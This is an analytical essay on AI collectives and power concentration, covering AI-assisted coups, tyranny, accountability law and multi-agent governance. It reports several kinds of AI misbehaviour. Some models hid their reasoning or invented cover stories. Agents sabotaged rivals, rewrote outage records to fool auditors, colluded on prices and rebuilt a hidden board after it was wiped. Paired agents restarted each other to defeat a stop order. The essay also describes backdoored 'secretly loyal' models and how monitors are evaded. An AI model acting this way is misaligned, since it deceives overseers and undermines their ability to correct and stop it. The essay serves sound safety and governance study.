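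A collective that no person directs is the least familiar case. Critch's production web is a fictional example. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes a much smaller case, in which groups of AI agents worked together in mid-2026 with nobody directing them. The agents chose leaders, pressured one another and tried to get resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and colleagues want to stop people building superhuman AI, so they have a reason to dramatize the story, and one of the agents' goals was simply to cheat on their tasks. Even so, the groups had no human leader whom anyone could have arrested or persuaded.

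### Why rulers have needed other people

In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several other senior officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officially, they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. But a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people largely because they needed people to take part, and the use of force is the most direct example of this need. An order to shoot into a crowd during a coup passes through many people, some of whom may have a conscience, relatives in the crowd, or a fear of prison if the coup fails. They can refuse, warn the other side, or carry out the order too slowly for it to matter.

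Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, and the model also has a 90% chance of obeying, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, so the coup has nearly a 90% chance of getting past this stage. The plotters could also test the model in private and retrain it until it obeyed, which they couldn't do with human commanders. The 12% is probably too low for real commanders, because they watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. Even so, replacing many people who can each refuse with copies of one model removes many of the chances for a coup to be stopped.

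If training made the model firmly refuse to help with coups, all 20 copies would refuse. Obedient AI is therefore dangerous mainly when the people who want to misuse it can also decide what it will obey.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three risk factors for a coup of this kind:

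- **A workforce loyal to its leaders.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person and not the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI developer trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve its users. The model passes its safety tests, the government installs it in the army or the civil service, and it waits for a signal.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anybody else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning, and use it to gain power until they can take the rest.

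The first suits people who already hold office. A secret loyalty could help someone with no public position. It would also be the hardest to notice, because the coup would seem to come from the government's own machines.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suppose. Steckler was writing about AI that acts without a human leader. His doubts also apply to the head of an AI company, who has no army, but they apply less to a president, who already commands one.

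Replacing human soldiers with robots would take time. Legislators, judges and generals would probably have years to object, and the robots would need factories and power stations where people might still work. But a government that feared falling behind a rival's automated army would have a respectable reason to go ahead, and its generals might agree.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If they had dismissed the soldiers who could have restrained it, a model with aims of its own could take power from them. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it gives everyone else little reassurance.

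*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% probability that a group of two dozen people or fewer will eventually control the future, if superintelligence comes before 2100 and AI reliably obeys whoever controls it. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model based on more gut estimates, so it is more useful as a guide to where nonplus sees the danger than as a measurement. Most of the probability comes from scenarios involving a head of government. The two likeliest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Scenarios involving only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

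A few people could also gain power without a coup. In an interview for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar told Qureshi that a small group of oligarchs might end up deciding foreign policy and investment even though elections still took place. Voters might accept this because they would be getting richer. She also doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speed, will work on people with vast and very fast AI workforces. If a court takes two years to hear a case, it can't do much about a decision that such a workforce carries out in an afternoon.

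### Who controls the strongest AI systems

Exclusive access already exists to some degree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, while others want training to stop. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

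The companies must therefore choose between releasing a dangerous model, which would spread the danger, and withholding it, which would concentrate power. One compromise is to sell outsiders particular services, such as scientific ones, without giving them the model itself. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

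The few executives whose companies have the strongest AI may not fully control it. According to Mills's sources, the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for it. The sources are anonymous, and the two companies may have different problems. But if the sources are right, the danger that no person will be in charge is at least as serious as the danger that a few people will.

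It is also uncertain whether governments could stop a company, as nonplus expects. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), published earlier that month, complains that the American rules for reviewing the most advanced models were secret and that only big companies had read them.

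The government has not given up its authority, however. In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe how Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The White House then declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies. But companies can only report what they notice. Görgen writes that OpenAI did not notice at first that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator.

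OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed fears that too few people could control AI, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman has suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Elon Musk has promised every American child a share in SpaceX. These plans would share wealth more than control, since a child with one share in SpaceX would have no real say in what the company does.

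### A state staffed by copies

Shulman's superorganisms would reduce a government's dependence on people who can refuse orders much further. The government could fill its army, civil service and police with copies of one mind that had passed its loyalty tests, and replace each copy before it had time to change sides.

Shulman thought there might be one such copy for every other resident. By comparison, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180, not counting informers. Its officers also got tired and bored, and sometimes sympathised with the people they watched.

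Replacing officials regularly with fresh copies could remove an old limit on the size of states. Empires have often broken up because a general or governor in a distant province turned his army against the capital, as Julius Caesar did. A governor replaced every month would have little time to develop ambitions. A state that could trust its officials however far away they were could in principle govern everywhere, and so become a singleton.

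Restarting police officers from the same saved state every morning has a weakness that Shulman's paper does not discuss. The officers have to learn from a briefing what happened the day before, which gives whoever writes the briefing great power over them. If they are loyal to the elected president, a usurper only has to tell them that he won the election. No test of their loyalty would detect the problem, because they would still be loyal. Letting them keep their memories would make them harder to fool, but would also let their values drift.

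### How long a tyranny could last

Tyrannies have usually ended. In a 2005 Econlib post previewing a book chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China began to move towards a market economy after Mao, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. He asked whether this was inherent in totalitarian rule or just luck.

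Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader hands power to another true believer, and that outside rivals make this difficult. The regime falls behind freer countries unless its future leaders learn about them, but some who do lose their faith. He therefore feared any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to compare with.

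80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. Copied minds could make all three less likely. A world state would have no foreign enemies, officials who never tire could watch every possible rebel, and an emulated ruler could go on ruling, or restart from an old copy whenever he began to soften. 80,000 Hours also mentions longer lives for leaders and technology to engineer citizens' behaviour, neither of which requires emulation.

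On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about one chance in 20,000 each year. But the risk would presumably be much higher when the technology first arrived, and he admitted that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork. North Korea's ruling family has managed two successions without any such technology and with a rich democracy next door. The country is poor as a result, as his theory predicts, but its example suggests that succession may be easier than he thought.

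### The case for a single order

The same copies could also protect people. Shulman thought they could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction as thoroughly as a tyrant's orders. They could also make treaties possible between countries that don't trust each other. Governments often refuse intrusive inspections because inspectors can also spy. Shulman's solution works like this:

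1. Each country contributes copies from its own lineage to joint inspection teams.
2. The teams run inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects them from tampering, and all the members see the same sensor readings.
3. Each member has its own way to raise the alarm, so no country can silence the team by corrupting the others.
4. Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to smuggle out secrets in code.
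5. The teams regularly return to their saved states and forget what they saw.

More countries could join until the arrangement amounted to a singleton, with the power to end forms of competition that hurt everyone. For example, a change to an emulation's software might make it 10% more productive but sometimes drive it mad. A lineage that refused the change might go bankrupt, so all lineages would adopt it, and after many such changes the population might have nothing left that people value. Similarly, settlers in space who used nearly all their resources to expand faster would overtake those who stopped to build somewhere worth living.

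A single order need not be oppressive. Bostrom points out that such an order could contain many independent groups with different goals. It might do little more than keep the peace, so that people hardly noticed it. It could preserve different kinds of society in case one went wrong. If people created it before anyone had a decisive lead in technology, it might also share the benefits more fairly than the winner of a race would.

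The philosopher Michael Huemer finds this kind of argument hard to answer, though he is sympathetic to libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020), he says that threats to the survival of intelligent life are an argument for a fairly intrusive state, but not for concentration camps or censorship. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, shares Bostrom's worry that nobody could emigrate from a bad world government, and adds that voters would understand its decisions even less than they understand national ones. Caplan thought that people who turned to world government to prevent other catastrophes might bring about a worse one.

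Perfect enforcement also does harm when the rules are wrong. The American constitution of 1787 required the return of escaped slaves. Many people broke the laws that implemented this requirement, and some officials did not enforce them. Incorruptible copies would have caught nearly every fugitive, and they would have been upholding the constitution. A single order therefore seems easiest to justify for a few narrow purposes, such as inspecting laboratories for biological weapons. Even then, inspectors strong enough to overrule every government could be hard to limit to that task.

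### Whether rivals would keep one another in check

The alternative is to rely on several powerful collectives to restrain one another. Power is still fairly widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Rivals give people somewhere to flee to and something to compare their own government with, and in Caplan's theory they make tyrannies less stable.

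A balance of power can disappear quickly if growth is fast and uneven. Suppose two blocs have emulation economies of equal size, and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four. After 48 weeks, the first has doubled 16 times and the second 12 times, so the first is 16 times as large. No real economy has grown nearly this fast. At familiar growth rates, a rival would have decades to catch up or find allies.

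Rivals can also keep the peace among themselves by harming someone else. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried that the others would become too strong, and they dealt with this partly by dividing up Poland in three rounds between 1772 and 1795, until none of it was left. The three powers restrained one another quite well, but this did not protect the Poles.

People's chances of avoiding the same fate would depend partly on how much power they still had. Suppose two AI-run blocs hold 45% and 40% of the world's power, and ordinary people hold the other 15%. Any two of the three can outweigh the third, so each bloc has a reason to seek people's support. If the shares are 55%, 44% and 1%, people can't tip the balance, and neither bloc needs to offer them anything. Even in the first case, the two blocs could make a deal with each other. A world with many rivals might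 therefore protect people well at first, but stop as machines replaced them in the economy and the army.

At least one collective is more likely to care about people if there are ten powerful ones than if there is only one. Keeping eight billion people comfortable might take a very small share of a vast automated economy's output, so one sympathetic collective could insist on it as part of a larger bargain. This seems to be the best argument for having many rivals, but it fails if competition leaves nothing to spare, or if the others would rather fight than give up that share.

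Rivals might also merge. The inspection teams that prevent two superorganisms from cheating would make it safer for them to combine, and Shulman expected emulations to try to form a singleton if they could solve the problems of coordination. Companies can merge without such inspections. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like the railway crashes could let the dominant AI firms absorb their competitors unless regulators act first.

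Other collectives may be less separate than they look. If two hostile armies both ran on the same developer's model, and the model were secretly loyal to that developer, the developer would have influence over both armies, and neither would discover this by watching the other.

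## Ways to keep a collective answerable to people

Safety testing can also miss what separate systems do together, because developers mostly test AI models one at a time. In 2025, Carichon and colleagues called for tests of whole groups of AI systems. But in August 2026, Anderson found hardly any such tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. The exceptions were some basic tests of Anthropic's Opus 5 and a game in which agents run competing vending machines.

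### Testing and organising teams of agents

Testing agents in groups can reveal behaviour that testing them alone would not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without being told about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept killing the others' work. This happened with every model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

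A team of agents that does well in one test may not do well in another. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that when several users each had their own agent, the agents often did worse than a single coordinator serving them all. But the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the model and setting. Developers would therefore have to test each team roughly as customers will use it, which costs much more than testing a model once.

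Monitoring has to cover the group as well as each agent. Anderson describes hackers who split a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. Someone who read each agent's record on its own could easily have missed the crime.

Shen and colleagues concluded that a team of aligned agents stays aligned only if it divides the work in a way that preserves the constraints on the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of preserving those constraints with the teams whose programs had missed so many sepsis cases. The table shows how much each change raised the average share of cases caught across five Claude models.

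| Change to the ordinary team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5, but possibly by chance |
| A written safety specification, which the manager shares with every coder | 15.2 |
| One coder with authority over the whole program's safety | 26.4 |
| The specification and the safety lead together | 31.8 |
| For comparison, a single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

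The safety lead could change any file. Teams with a lead tested the finished program more often and fixed more of the problems they found. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each coder more cautious about their own part. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either.

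In the news task, the lead and the specification together nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind. In the consultancy, an ethics lead outside the chain of command was enough for Opus 4.1 teams to outperform single agents. This safety had drawbacks, since catching more sepsis cases meant treating more people and spending more money.

A lead can enforce only the constraints it can see. *Global Coherence* (2026) recommends that every rule spanning several roles have an owner who sees everything the rule covers. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100, and each checks the balance before placing a $60 order. If they check at the same moment, both orders look affordable and the team spends $120. A lead who reads summaries would find out only after the money was spent. Software that checks the shared total before each payment would prevent the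 mistake, and so would separate allowances of $50. With separate allowances, though, an agent that needs $70 couldn't use the $30 the other has left over.

Written safety instructions can also make a group of agents behave worse. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) put agents in groups of ten and varied how many of them had safety instructions. In English, having more agents with the instructions lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by about 1.8 standard deviations, but in Japanese it raised the index by about 0.8. In half of the 16 languages tested, the instructions had no effect or made the groups worse. The reversal in Japanese did not appear with every model, and the models are now old. Still, a company that tests a team of agents in English should probably test it again in Japanese before selling it in Japan.

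### Making companies and their managers answer

A safety lead that is an AI agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so somebody outside the team has to answer for the harm it does. Courts have struggled to assign responsibility even when companies are run by people. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because English law required proof that one of its leading figures was personally guilty. Under a 2007 act, a British court can convict an organisation if the way its senior managers ran it played a substantial part in the gross negligence that caused a death.

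List and Pettit argue for holding a company responsible as well as its staff, because if twenty people each make a small, excusable mistake, blaming only individuals leaves most of the harm unaccounted for. People could even organise themselves so that this always happened. They think a group can bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that company law could be a model for groups of AI agents.

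Fining a company works because its owners lose money, so a company with no owners would be harder to punish. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might already allow such a company. Somebody would found a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Other scholars dispute this. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, though two companies that owned each other might get round that rule. Britain's Companies Act of 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. A court can therefore summon somebody, but that person may not understand what the company is doing.

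In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List proposed that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems can act on moral reasons or somebody else has taken on the liability. Regulators can check much more easily whether somebody has accepted liability than whether a machine can act on moral reasons. But whoever accepts it must be able to pay. Suppose a subsidiary with $1 million in assets runs an AI business that has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $10,000, because the subsidiary can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would make them pay for much more of the risk. Tomašev and colleagues recommend it for AI agents, though insurers would struggle to price disasters that have never happened.

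A government can also require a named person to answer for each kind of decision, as Britain has required of banks since 2016. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves a theorem that limits this approach for groups of people and AI agents. One of its conditions is that nobody should bear more responsibility than their knowledge of the outcome justifies. If three managers contributed to an accident, and their knowledge justifies shares of 30%, 20% and 10%, none of them can fairly bear the remaining 40%. According to the theorem, once a group is autonomous enough, no scheme can respect such limits and still assign all the responsibility to individuals.

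The law can avoid the gap by dropping the condition. The owner of a tiger has to pay for the people it mauls, even if he had every reason to think the cage was secure. It seems fair to make someone pay compensation on that basis, but much less fair to imprison them. The company itself could also bear the remaining 40%, as List and Pettit's argument would suggest.

The named person may become a scapegoat. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whom they accused of watching a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She may have deserved it, but she had not designed the system, which relied on one bored person to notice its mistakes. A named manager needs the power to stop a decision and enough time to understand it, so the company may have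 to decide more slowly.

Auditors need records that the group can't rewrite. In Strange Loop Canon's simulation of a company, the agents altered their accounts of an outage until the accounts all agreed, so an auditor who read only the final version would have found nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose logs that agents can add to but never change. These would preserve the early, accurate entries but not help if the first entry was false.

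### Leaving, objecting and dissolving the group

Courts act after the harm is done, and they may be slow. Members can sometimes protect themselves sooner by leaving. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. Their departure hurt the government because West Germany gave them citizenship and work, and because the East needed the doctors and engineers it was losing.

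If either condition fails, a right to leave is worth little. Suppose a company gives a worker pay and conditions worth 100 to her, and her best alternative is worth 90. The company can take away 10 before she would do better elsewhere. If automated companies then undercut every employer that relies on people, and her best alternative falls to 20, the law still allows her to leave, but the company can take away 80 before she would do better elsewhere. And if a machine can do her job as well as she can, the company loses nothing when she leaves.

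The right to leave a state or a group of linked minds stays valuable only if people outside it can make a living without competing with it, for example from land or a share in a public fund. Several independent funds would leave people less dependent on whoever ran any one of them, but they would cost more to run, and a powerful group could still try to seize them.

Members who stay need to be able to object, and the others need to listen. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each fact that would have corrected this was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in groups that chose wrongly were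 free to disagree, but they either kept their information to themselves or gave up once the others seemed to agree.

A veto is hard to ignore, but it can paralyse a group. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do this, which helped leave Poland too weak to resist partition. Even honest members can block too much. If each of 100 members has an independent 1% chance of vetoing a good proposal, it passes only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If a veto took ten members, good proposals would almost never fail by accident, but a minority of nine could not block a harmful one. A veto that covers only a few matters, such as any change to the right to leave, would protect single members on those matters while blocking far fewer good proposals.

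Members could also agree that the group will expire every ten years unless they vote to renew it. But they can't credibly threaten to let it expire if they can't live without it, as in Critch's story of the production web. American law requires the largest banks to plan how they could fail without bringing down the rest of the financial system. A city whose water supply depends on AI agents could go further and have people run the pumps without the agents for one day each year. This would be expensive and might delay some of the water, but it would show whether people still knew how to run the pumps.

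All these protections slow a group down, so groups without them may outcompete those that have them. A country might therefore hesitate to adopt them alone. Adopting them would be easier if rivals did so together and could check on one another, perhaps through the treaty inspectors that Shulman imagined.

### Rules for economies of agents

A company can redesign or stop its own agents, but not the agents they trade with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts systems by who can govern them. An organisation that runs every agent can act alone. Organisations that share a marketplace need agreed rules. On the open internet nobody is in charge, and safety depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

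*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes building controlled markets for agents before open ones become dominant. Every agent would have an unforgeable identifier linked to its legal owner. Its reputation would then be meaningful, because it could not escape a bad record by taking a new name. Before risky work, it would deposit money that it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Barriers between parts of the market would limit connections, so that an agent that runs code could not directly contact one that handles private data. The paper adds that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing in a market with no outside connections.

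Most of these proposals are untested, but there is some evidence that penalties work better than written rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI-run firms decide how much of several products to make. Each firm could earn more by quietly dividing the products with the other instead of competing. The study included 90 runs under each set of rules.

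| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| A written ban on collusion | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring, warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | $66,815 |

The difference between no rules and the written ban could easily be chance, and firms running GPT-5 Mini actually colluded more under the ban. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, rising with repeated violations. To see why they might deter a firm, suppose collusion raises its profit from 100 to 130. If the monitor catches it with probability *p* and takes a fraction *f* of its profit, collusion doesn't pay when

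130 × (1 − *fp*) < 100

The monitor has to catch the firm more than about 66% of the time if the fine is 35%, but only about 31% of the time if the fine is 75%.

The experiment probably overstates how well the monitor works. The monitor looked for specialised firms and for markets dominated by one firm, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same two measures to score collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in some other way. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend changing thresholds that agents can't see. Cutting off private messages is not enough either. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents with no private channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching public listings.

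Fines also come too late if trouble spreads in seconds. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for limited computer time sent the system 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Stock exchanges pause trading after a sharp fall in prices, and Tomašev and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for agents. A breaker might first slow down the busiest agents or make each transaction cost more, and halt the whole market only if that failed.

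An order to stop has to reach every job that agents have passed to other agents. Anderson cites research showing that agents which each accept correction can still form a group that doesn't. For example, two agents might always obey an order to stop, but each might also have the job of restarting the other after a crash. If an operator stops them one at a time, each will restart the other. Similarly, OpenAI wiped the hidden message board of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, without knowing that the board existed, and the agents eventually set it up again.

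Whoever runs the registry of agents and holds the emergency switch has power over the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these controls and use them as weapons. Splitting the power among several regulators would make capture harder, but an emergency stop that needs three signatures may come too late. One compromise would let any single regulator stop the market for an hour but require a majority to extend the stop.

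Research on these questions has only recently attracted much money. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million in funding from the company and partners including Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The money is for work on realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, identity and reputation systems, and oversight. Single grants can be as large as $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The foundation's September memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, calls for ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.

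### Protecting people who do not want to merge

Nobody can yet merge minds, so rules on merging have to be based on analogy. Britain's rules for living organ donors are a useful model. An independent assessor interviews the donor and the recipient, separately and together, to check that nobody has pressured or paid the donor. An assessor could do the same before each increase in the connection between two people's brains, as long as they could still be interviewed as two people.

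A six-month waiting period between stages would help people who had acted on impulse or fallen for a fraud. It would do less for a lawyer who wants to merge because linked rivals are taking her clients, since she would still be losing them six months later. But the delay would also give other people time to object. A doctor's patients could ask her to remove their secrets from any memory she planned to share, if that were possible, and creditors could settle who would owe them money.

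People who refuse to link their brains also need protection. Wisconsin made it illegal in 2006 to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and a similar law could stop employers from demanding brain links, but it would not stop clients from preferring linked lawyers. A government could ban linked people from some professions, but if linked doctors were better at finding cancers, the ban would lead to deaths.

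A tax might do less harm. Suppose a city has 100 linked lawyers who earn 150 each, and 100 others whose earnings have fallen from 100 to 70. A 20% tax on the linked lawyers would raise enough to bring the others back to 100 and leave the linked ones with 120, more than they earned before. But linked lawyers might move to a city without the tax. If they stayed and all but ten of the others joined them, with earnings unchanged, a tax of about 1% would be enough, though the ten who refused would have very few votes to defend it.
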